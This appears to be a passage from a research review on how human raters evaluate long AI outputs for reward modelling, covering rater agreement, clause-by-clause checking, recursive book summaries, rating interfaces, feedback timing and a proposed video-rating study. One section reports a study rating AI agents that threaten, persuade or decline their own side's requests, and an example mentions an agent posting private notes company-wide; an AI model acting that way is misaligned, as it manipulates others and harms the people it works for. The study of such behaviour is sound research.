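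A rater who only reads the transcript can also miss what the conversation was like for the user. *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (Chu, Ai and colleagues, 2022) found some consistency but considerable differences between users' ratings and outsiders'. In the study by Gooding and Grefenstette, an AI judge that read the transcripts picked the more satisfying of two conversations 70% of the time. A program that used only timing and measures of how far messages strayed from one another was right 68% of the time, and combining the two raised accuracy to 80%. Some of what satisfied or annoyed users, such as a long wait for a reply, is hard to see in the text.

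### Checking a document clause by clause

Raters can judge a document as a whole or check it in small units. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared these approaches on 120 summaries of science-fiction stories and medical papers. Three raters either scored how faithful the whole summary was to the original or decided whether the original supported each clause. In the second case, the summary's score was the percentage of clauses the rater judged to be supported.

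The table shows how much the three raters' scores for the same summary typically varied, as a standard deviation on a 100-point scale:

| Summaries | Whole summary | Clause by clause |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Medical papers | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Medical papers, with less copying from the original | 11.7 | 9.3 |

Part of this improvement comes from averaging. The story summaries averaged 227 words, or perhaps 24 clauses. If each rater gets a random 10% of the clauses wrong, two raters will disagree about 18% of them, but their scores for the summary will vary by only about six points because most of the errors cancel out. When Krishna and colleagues used a random half of each rater's judgments, the variation rose by 30–40%. Purely random errors would raise it by 41%, so the result fits this explanation quite well.

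The smaller variation therefore doesn't show that raters judged more carefully, though scores that depend less on who gave them are still useful. In the story results, the raters differed as well as the scoring approach, because the whole-summary scores came from an earlier study. Both approaches ranked the story summarisers in the same order.

In a separate test with planted errors, raters needed a median of 41 seconds to check a clause, so checking 24 clauses would take about 17 minutes. Raters also said they had to read the original stories, which averaged about 5,200 words.

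Scores from half of the clauses ranked the summaries much as the full scores did, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.78 to 0.89. But if a summary has only one false clause, a rater who checks a random half has a 50% chance of missing it, and three raters who each check their own random half will all miss it 12.5% of the time. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. The systems they tested made many errors, and the shortcut will work less well as summaries get more accurate.

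As with the checklist for generated videos, a single serious fault barely lowers the average. One false clause in 24 lowers the score by about four points, even if it names the wrong murderer. A summary that never mentions the murder loses no points for the omission, because there is no false clause to mark. Krishna and colleagues tested only faithfulness, and warn that their findings may not apply to coherence or to whether a summary covers what matters.

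### Judging summaries of summaries

Few raters can read a whole novel for every judgment. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, avoided this by splitting the task:

1. Software cuts the book into passages, and a model summarises each one.
2. The software joins the summaries of consecutive passages, typically 10 to 13 of them, and the model summarises the joined text. This repeats until one summary covers the book.
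3. At any stage, a rater can compare two summaries of the same input. These comparisons train the summariser through a reward model.

The books averaged more than 100,000 words, and the researchers estimate that judgments based on reading the whole book would have cost over 50 times as much.

Here, the model combines the summaries and the raters' scores stay separate, whereas in LongEval software combines the scores. Raters judge each summary only against the text it was made from, and the model's reward for that summary depends only on their judgment. A chapter summary can therefore score well even if it leaves out a clue that turns out to solve the mystery. The final summary can also score well, because the clue was already missing from its input.

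Misreadings can pass from one summary to the next in the same way. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only the passage and described a marriage proposal. A rater at the next stage would see a summary that mentions a proposal and would have no reason to object when the next summary repeated it.

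Wu and colleagues also worry about themes that build up through small details, such as growing resentment between two characters. Each detail may be too minor for a chapter summary, so the theme can disappear even when every omission is sensible. Important details can also be lost by chance. If each round of summarising has an 80% chance of keeping a detail, the detail has only a 51% chance of surviving three rounds.

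To test the whole-book summaries, two people read each of 40 recent books in full. They scored these summaries significantly lower than raters had scored the summaries at any single stage, which the researchers attribute to errors accumulating across stages. The whole-book summaries also tended to read like lists of events, and only about 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7.

The model in that study could process only 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. Current models can process a whole novel at once, so the book no longer has to be split up for the summariser, but most raters still need it in pieces. Developers who collect judgments of pieces could also have a few people read the whole text, to learn what raters miss when they see only part of it.

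### Is the problem length or the question?

Long transcripts can produce very poor agreement. For *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) had 247 people rate 300 transcripts in which one AI agent tried to win another's approval or negotiated with it. Each transcript took 10 to 40 minutes. Raters answered up to four yes-or-no questions about the first agent, then checked an automatic scorer's findings. Two people rated 53 of the transcripts:

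| Question about the first agent | Same answer | Kappa |
|---|---:|---:|
| Did it make a threat? | 77% | 0.39 |
| Did it go beyond neutral facts to persuade? | 58% | 0.17 |
| Did it change its proposal or make new commitments? | 72% | 0.09 |
| Did it decline to do something its own side had asked? | 66% | 0.08 |
| All questions | 68% | 0.27 |

The overall kappa is higher than three of the four separate ones, probably because some behaviours were more common than others. Raters who know that persuasion is common and refusal is rare will agree more than chance predicts across the whole set, even if they can't tell which transcripts contain either behaviour.

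Raters answered these questions about largely the same transcripts, so length alone can't explain why they agreed more about threats than about refusals. Threats may be easier to define. But with only 53 transcripts, each kappa could be off by about 0.3, and the ranking of the questions by agreement might change in a larger sample.

Raters probably disagreed partly because they read the questions differently, and not only because they missed things in a long text. They answered yes 33% of the time. If they had understood the questions in the same way, never said yes by mistake, and missed things independently, each would have had to overlook about half of the real cases to disagree as often as they did. The correct answer would then be yes about 64% of the time. The automatic scorer answered yes only 36% of the time, so it would also have had to miss nearly half of the cases.

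The researchers reread 48 cases in which raters had disagreed with the scorer. They judged 12 to be errors by the scorer and attributed almost all of the rest to ambiguous instructions. For example, when an agent offered a change after the other side had rejected its proposal, the scorer counted this as changing the proposal and the raters didn't. The review is useful evidence of vague categories, but weaker evidence of why two raters disagree with each other, because the researchers gave priority to cases in which both raters had rejected the scorer's answer. That would leave out many slips by a single rater.

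Lack of practice is another possible cause. The 247 people gave 353 ratings, about 1.4 each, so most had little chance to learn where the boundaries were.

Other studies suggest that agreement between raters depends less on length than on the question and the training. In the study by de Langis and colleagues, raters read short texts and chose the more helpful answer, but their Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.25. In *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026), two raters applied six yes-or-no categories to 150 short exchanges and reached kappas of 0.74 to 1.00.

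Raters can also agree well on long material. When Krishna and colleagues planted clear errors in summaries of long stories, raters agreed with a kappa of 0.71. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts looked for four kinds of failure in transcripts of AI agents working together, with moderate to substantial agreement. They worked from definitions, borderline cases and worked examples from real transcripts. Agreement was lowest when they had to find every invented value in a long chain of reasoning, which suggests that length does more harm when raters must search the whole text. Raters of agent trajectories likewise agree well on whether a task succeeded but poorly on which step caused a failure.

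These studies differ in too many ways to separate the causes. A better experiment would start with short transcripts and make longer versions by adding uneventful turns, so that the evidence stayed the same. Some raters would get the original questions, and others would get clearer questions that settled the known borderline cases. If agreement fell on the longer transcripts even with the clearer questions, length itself would be a problem. If the clearer questions raised agreement equally at both lengths, vague categories would be a separate problem. The experiment would need more than 53 transcripts per group, because at that size even a difference of 0.2 in the overall kappa would be barely distinguishable from sampling noise.

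Researchers could run a check with less work by reusing transcripts that two people have already rated. When the two disagree, researchers could show each rater the passage the other relied on and ask whether they had noticed it. A rater who hadn't noticed it and now changes their answer had missed the evidence, while one who had noticed it and still disagrees is probably interpreting the question differently.

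## Which interfaces and forms of feedback make long outputs easier to judge?

Several tools make raters more consistent or more comfortable, but hardly any studies have tested whether these tools make raters more accurate on long outputs. Most of the experiments used short clips, and the longest recordings lasted about two minutes. The tools can also steer raters towards whatever the designer chose to show them, and some save less time than they seem to.

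### Side-by-side playback

If a rater watches two videos in a row, the memory of the first may have faded by the end of the second. In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, Bewley and Lecue (2022) avoided this by playing both videos side by side in an endless loop, with no time limit. They hoped to "partially mitigate the peak-end effect" by letting raters review every part many times. They didn't compare this with ordinary playback, so their study doesn't show how much it helped.

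Looping a video could weaken a recency effect even if it doesn't improve raters' memory. If raters answer at random points in the loop, the last thing they saw could come from any part of the video, and the extra weight they give it would average out across raters. But raters may wait for the end of a loop before they answer. Researchers could check this by recording the playback position when each rater answers.

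Replays take little time when clips are short. Bewley and Lecue estimate that about 600 answers took an hour, or six seconds each. With three-minute videos, each replay adds three minutes, and the rater has to divide attention between two videos throughout. Watching both at once probably makes it easier to see which picture is sharper, but harder to follow a mistake whose consequences appear two minutes later.

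### Pointing out differences

In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) first interviewed 12 people who had compared videos of a robot arm moving cans. Some had overlooked details, such as a slight collision between a can and the table, and some had changed their criteria as they saw more of what the robot could do.

The researchers built an interface called FARPLS in response. Raters can use its buttons to replay key moments, such as each collision or the point where the robot lets go of the can. It also finds the most unusual feature of each trajectory, measured in standard deviations from the average, and charts it against the rest of the dataset. Raters see varied pairs first, so they learn early how much the trajectories differ.

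In the test, 21 people used FARPLS and 21 used an ordinary side-by-side display. Each person judged 105 pairs and then judged 10 of them again at intervals. FARPLS users repeated their earlier answer 89% of the time, compared with 79% for the others. They also found the work less boring, but they took 31 minutes on average, compared with 23 for the others. Reported mental effort did not differ significantly between the groups.

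A rough calculation suggests that the extra consistency didn't quite make up for the extra time. Suppose inconsistency comes from random slips on a two-way choice, and *q* is the chance that a rater gives their usual answer. The rater then repeats an answer with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², so *q* is about 0.94 with FARPLS and 0.88 without it. When two outputs are similar, an answer's value for finding out which one people prefer is roughly proportional to (2*q* − 1)². Each FARPLS answer is therefore worth about 1.34 answers given without it, but it took 1.39 times as long.

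The interface would be more useful if it showed raters things they otherwise miss, because collecting more answers can't correct for what raters don't notice. It seems to have done so. Of the 21 people who used the ordinary display, 14 said they had overlooked contact force, which the video doesn't show, and 8 said they had overlooked the angle between the gripper and the can. But Lyu and colleagues didn't train a reward model, so it is unclear whether noticing more would lead to better rewards.

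Some of the consistency may also have come from the design of the test. FARPLS praised raters who repeated an earlier answer and suggested a rest to those who didn't, which could have encouraged people to remember their answers. The charts could also have made raters more consistent by drawing their attention to the same unusual features, even if those features weren't important.

The robot clips lasted only a few seconds. Buttons that jump to a collision would save much more searching in a long recording, although someone has to decide beforehand which events get a button. A program can detect a collision, but it would have needed a special check to notice that the coding agent in the earlier example was in the wrong folder.

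### Asking for a reason

A preference shows which output a rater liked but not why. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, had people compare routes that a simulated robot took around obstacles. For each choice, they ticked one or more reasons, such as safe clearance, a shorter path or smoothness. The reward model then learned to predict both the choice and the reasons:

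$$L = L_{\text{choice}} + 0.2\,L_{\text{reason}} + 0.001\,L_{\text{smooth}}$$

Each *L* is a training penalty. The last discourages very large rewards and sudden changes in reward from one step to the next, and it needs no extra work from raters. Nayak and colleagues trained reward models on 350 comparisons, with and without the second and third penalties. They added each learned reward to the robot's ordinary task reward, with a weight of 0.1 or 0.2. Three people then compared the resulting routes without knowing which method had produced them.

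| Penalties used | Success, weight 0.1 | Preferred by people, weight 0.1 | Success, weight 0.2 | Preferred by people, weight 0.2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Choice | 67% | 33% | 65% | 23% |
| Choice and reason | 73% | 65% | 68% | 67% |
| Choice and smoothness | 75% | 68% | 82% | 82% |
| All three | 78% | 67% | 73% | 80% |

Reasons clearly helped compared with choices alone. But the smoothness penalty did better than reasons on all four results, and adding reasons to the penalty improved only one of them. The case for collecting reasons in this task is therefore weak, especially as the researchers didn't measure how much longer raters took.

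Reasons might be more useful for long outputs if raters said which moment each reason referred to. In this study, the model averaged its description of the whole route before predicting the reasons, so "safe clearance" could refer to any moment. A reason like "the face changes at 1:40" would give a reward model much more information. Reasons can also show what a rater missed. If someone prefers an agent's work for its clear summary and doesn't mention that the agent posted private notes to the whole company, they probably didn't see the post.

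A list of reasons can also influence the judgment, because a rater who sees "smoothness" on the list may start looking for it. Raters may also choose first and find a justification afterwards. Letting them write reasons in their own words would avoid the list's suggestions, but software would then have to interpret what they wrote.

### Selecting the turning points

People could rate only the moments when something seems to change, instead of a whole recording. Moon, Melhart and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PREFAB* with people who played a two-minute shooting game and then rated how excited they had felt. The players weren't judging an AI system, but they faced a similar problem in rating a long recording.

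PREFAB works in four steps:

1. A model trained on recordings and ratings from earlier players predicts how the new player's excitement rose and fell.
2. Software finds the peaks and dips in the predicted curve and cuts a clip of at least five seconds around each.
3. The player rates only those clips.
4. Software fills each gap with a straight line that continues the trend of the clip before it.

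Twenty-five people tried rating a full recording, clips from it, and the same clips after a preview of each. The clips covered 68% of the recording on average, but previews raised the total viewing time to as much as 136% of the recording's length. Even so, 16 people liked clips with previews best, 7 preferred the full recording, and 2 preferred clips without previews. People also found clips with previews less tiring than the full recording and felt more confident in their ratings.

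To check accuracy, Moon and colleagues took ratings of full recordings, kept only the parts around the turning points, and reconstructed the rest. The rank correlation between the original and reconstructed curves averaged 0.69. The turning points in this check seem to have come from the full ratings, so points chosen by the prediction model might give a worse match.

Moon and colleagues justify the selection with the peak-end rule, which is a doubtful basis for training a reward model. If raters neglect long, uneventful stretches, leaving those stretches out builds the neglect into the data. The method also depends on the model detecting a change. A sudden blur would probably count as a turning point, but a slow drift might not, and a silent failure looks like any other step. Developers could test the selection by adding a few randomly chosen stretches. If raters found serious faults just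 as often in those, the selection wouldn't be working.

### Showing the rater a score

Showing raters a score could help them decide between similar outputs, but they might simply copy it. The volunteers in *Residual Reward Models* saw each segment's total score, and most of them still preferred the lower-scoring segment in some comparisons. But the paper doesn't report how often they disagreed with the totals, and the study had no group that judged without seeing the scores.

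The volunteers gave 400 answers about 50-step segments of 500-step runs. The researchers asked them to avoid ties, which probably made the score most influential when people couldn't see a difference.

Those scores came from the simulator's true reward, which a developer who is still learning the reward doesn't have. The obvious substitute is the current reward model's prediction. Suppose raters can't decide in 30% of pairs and always follow the predicted score in those pairs, where it is wrong 40% of the time. Then 12% of all answers would put the reward model's mistakes back into its training data. Random guesses would be wrong slightly more often, in 15% of all answers, but their errors would mostly cancel out.

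A safer design would record the rater's answer first, then show the score and let the rater revise the answer. The developer could then see how often the score changed raters' answers, and train on the first answers if the score seemed to mislead them.

### Feedback while the agent acts

Raters can give feedback while an agent is acting, before they have seen the whole trajectory. In TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement; Knox and Stone, 2009), a person watches an agent live and signals approval or disapproval. The agent learns to predict these signals and chooses the action it predicts will be rated highest. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) combined this method with neural networks. With 15 minutes of human feedback, its agent played the Atari game Bowling better than people did.

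By the time a person reacts, the agent has usually moved on, so TAMER divides the credit among recent actions. Suppose an action starts at time *t*ₛ and ends at *t*ₑ, and the signal arrives at time *t*_f. The action's weight is

$$w = \int_{t_f-t_e}^{t_f-t_s} f(u)\,du$$

Here *f(u)* describes how likely a delay of *u* seconds is, so *w* is the probability that the person was responding to that action. The training loss is the squared error in predicting the signal, multiplied by *w*.

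Warnell and colleagues treated all delays between 0.2 and 4 seconds as equally likely. An action that began 2 seconds before the signal and ended 1.5 seconds before it therefore has a weight of 0.5/3.8, or 13%. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) follows Knox and Stone in using a gamma distribution, which rises quickly and then tails off, with an average delay of 0.56 seconds. The two assumptions spread the credit very differently:

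| When the action happened | Gamma distribution | Equally likely delays |
|---|---:|---:|
| Up to 0.5 seconds before the signal | 53% | 8% |
| 0.5 to 1 second before | 34% | 13% |
| 1 to 1.5 seconds before | 10% | 13% |
| More than 1.5 seconds before | 3% | 66% |

An action can also receive credit from several signals. The version of TAMER in *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* (2019) adds them together.

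Neither distribution would fit the television raters who took six to eight seconds to move a slider to the right position. Pressing a button may be faster, and developers could measure each rater's delay using practice events at known times. But reaction delay is different from the time it takes to discover a mistake. When the coding agent's error at step 2 was discovered at step 23, any of these rules would have assigned the blame to the most recent steps.

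What people mean by a signal also matters. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) points out that TAMER ignores future rewards because it assumes the trainer has already considered them. If a robot must cross mud to reach its goal, a trainer who thinks ahead will approve of the first muddy step, but one who reacts only to the mud will disapprove, and the robot may never cross. The 2019 version instead adds up predicted signals over time, which suits the second trainer better. The regret and partial-return models differ in much the same way.

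### Drawing a curve over a recording

Reward sketching is a calmer form of continuous feedback because the rater works from a recording. The rater draws a curve that shows progress towards a goal, according to *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026), which credits the method to Cabi and colleagues. If the software lets raters redraw the curve, they can correct it with hindsight. A rater who discovers the wrong folder at step 23 could go back and lower the curve from step 2 onwards. This takes extra time, and raters may not bother to do it.

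A curve of progress still needs converting into a reward. Let *p* be the height of the curve. If the reward at each step is the change in height, the rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_t-p_{t-1}) = p_T-p_0$$

Everything between the start and the end cancels out, which suits a task where only the result matters. It would be a poor way to score a film, because a blurred middle would not lower the score if the picture was sharp again by the end.

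If the reward at each step is the height itself, the middle of the run affects the total. But an agent can then collect more reward by staying at 0.9 for long enough than by reaching 1 and stopping, because every step adds to the total. Making every run the same length prevents this only if an agent that has finished keeps earning 1 per step.

### Segment scores or one verdict?

Scoring short segments separately puts much less strain on memory. Raters answer soon after seeing the evidence, and the software can shuffle the segments so that those from the end of a video don't always come last. Giving a single score takes one viewing instead of the two needed for a comparison. Kharyal and colleagues cite earlier research in which people found ratings less effortful than comparisons. Ratings can also record that both outputs are bad.

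Kharyal and colleagues' method uses only the order of the ratings, so the developer doesn't have to decide how much reward separates "neutral" from "good". At each training step, it takes one trajectory from each category, such as "bad" (0), "neutral" (1) and "good" (2), and ranks them by predicted total reward, with 0 for the lowest. The penalty is the average squared difference between rank and category number. If a neutral, a good and a bad trajectory have predicted ranks of 0, 2 and 1, the penalty is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67. The method did better than an earlier rating-based one in a test with real people. Its mathematical guarantees assume that raters never make mistakes.

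What segment scores lose is the relation between distant moments. A simple formula for the value of a whole output shows this:

$$V = \sum_i a_i + \sum_{i<j} b_{ij}$$

Here *a* is the value of a segment by itself, and *b* is what a pair of segments adds or takes away when they appear in the same output. If a character has different faces in segments 2 and 7, both segments may look fine and have high *a* values. The inconsistency lowers *b*₂₇, so raters who score each segment separately would miss it, however many scores they gave.

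Raters could judge pairs of segments instead, but this soon takes a lot of time. A three-minute video contains nine 20-second segments, which form 36 pairs. Watching every pair would take 24 minutes, compared with three minutes for watching the whole video once. Showing a still from the opening beside each later segment would take less time, and would let raters notice a changed face if the character appears in the opening.

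A verdict on the whole output, by contrast, doesn't show which moments mattered. In one of Bewley and Lecue's tasks, an agent had to get through a maze to food. Most of the recorded trajectories that reached the top third of the maze went on to the food, and the algorithm spread the credit for a good trajectory evenly over time. It therefore rewarded the whole top third, so the trained agent solved most of the maze but had no incentive to go on to the food. With scores for short segments, the algorithm could have distinguished reaching the food from only reaching the top third.

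No study seems to have collected both segment scores and overall verdicts on the same long outputs and compared the reward models trained on each.

### A proposal for 200 three-minute videos

The following design is a proposal that nobody has run. In it, a developer has 200 three-minute generated videos and 60 hours of rater time, and wants to collect useful training data and measure how much recency and fatigue affect it.

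Thirty-six raters each spend 12 minutes on practice and 88 minutes on rating, just under the 90 minutes that Schatz and colleagues recommend as a limit. A full video takes four minutes, including the answer and a short pause. A 20-second segment takes half a minute. The software picks 60 of the 200 videos at random for full viewing:

| Group | What the raters do | Raters | First-time ratings | Repeats | Hours |
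|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Slider | Watch 60 videos with a slider, then give a verdict | 12 | 240 | 24 | 17.6 |
| Verdict only | Watch the same 60 videos and give a verdict | 12 | 240 | 24 | 17.6 |
| Segments | Score segments from all 200 videos | 12 | 1,920 | 192 | 17.6 |
| Practice | Learn the task and the range of quality | All 36 | | | 7.2 |
| Total | | 36 | 2,400 | 240 | 60 |

In the first two groups, each rater sees 20 different videos and two repeats, and four raters in each group see every video. Two of the four work through the list forwards and two backwards. Raters give their verdicts on a five-point scale and write down any faults they notice.

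**Recency.** The developer makes two copies of 15 of the 60 videos and adds the same 20-second blur to both, near the beginning of one and near the end of the other. Two raters in each group see each copy. If ratings of the same copy typically vary by 0.7 points, the difference between early and late blur will have a standard error of about 0.18 points in each group. A half-point effect, like the one in the 1995 television experiment, should therefore be detectable.

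Comparing the two groups would show whether the slider removes the effect, as it did for Hands and Avons. This comparison is less certain, with a standard error of about 0.26. If late blur lowered ratings by an extra half point without a slider and had no extra effect with one, the result would be suggestive but not conclusive.

The lists run in both directions, so a video that comes first for two raters comes last for two others. Each group gives 120 verdicts in the first half of the session and 120 in the second, on the same videos. A drift of 0.3 points from fatigue would be easy to see.

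The written notes would show whether raters miss more as they tire. The two groups together would have 60 chances to notice the blur in the first half of the session and 60 in the second. A fall in detection from 80% to 60% would probably be clear, but a fall to 70% could easily be chance. Raters might also do worse because they had got used to the faults. Giving half of them a ten-minute break would help distinguish this from tiredness, but would take three more hours.

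Two repeats per rater are too few to measure one person's consistency, but pooled across raters they give a rough idea of how consistent each group is. The 16 repeats per rater in the segment group would be more informative, especially if the second showing came at least half an hour after the first.

The segment group scores the original versions of the 60 fully viewed videos, without the added blur. Two raters score each of a video's nine segments, where possible one early in their session and the other late in theirs. Two raters also score each of three randomly placed segments from each of the other 140 videos. Scoring the segments from those 140 videos takes seven hours, not counting repeats, whereas four full viewings of each video would take 37 hours.

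Shuffling also helps to separate a decline in the video from a decline in the rater's attention, because someone rating shuffled segments may see the end of a video at any point in their session. If both the slider ratings and the segment scores fall in the last minute of a video, the picture probably got worse. If only the slider ratings fall, the cause may be the rater's state or a fault that depends on earlier scenes.

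The 45 videos without added blur would show what segment ratings miss. If a video's segments average 4 but its verdict is 2, the developer should read the raters' notes and look for a fault such as a changed face. If such cases are rare, most of the next batch could go to segment raters, at about a fifth of the cost of four full viewings.
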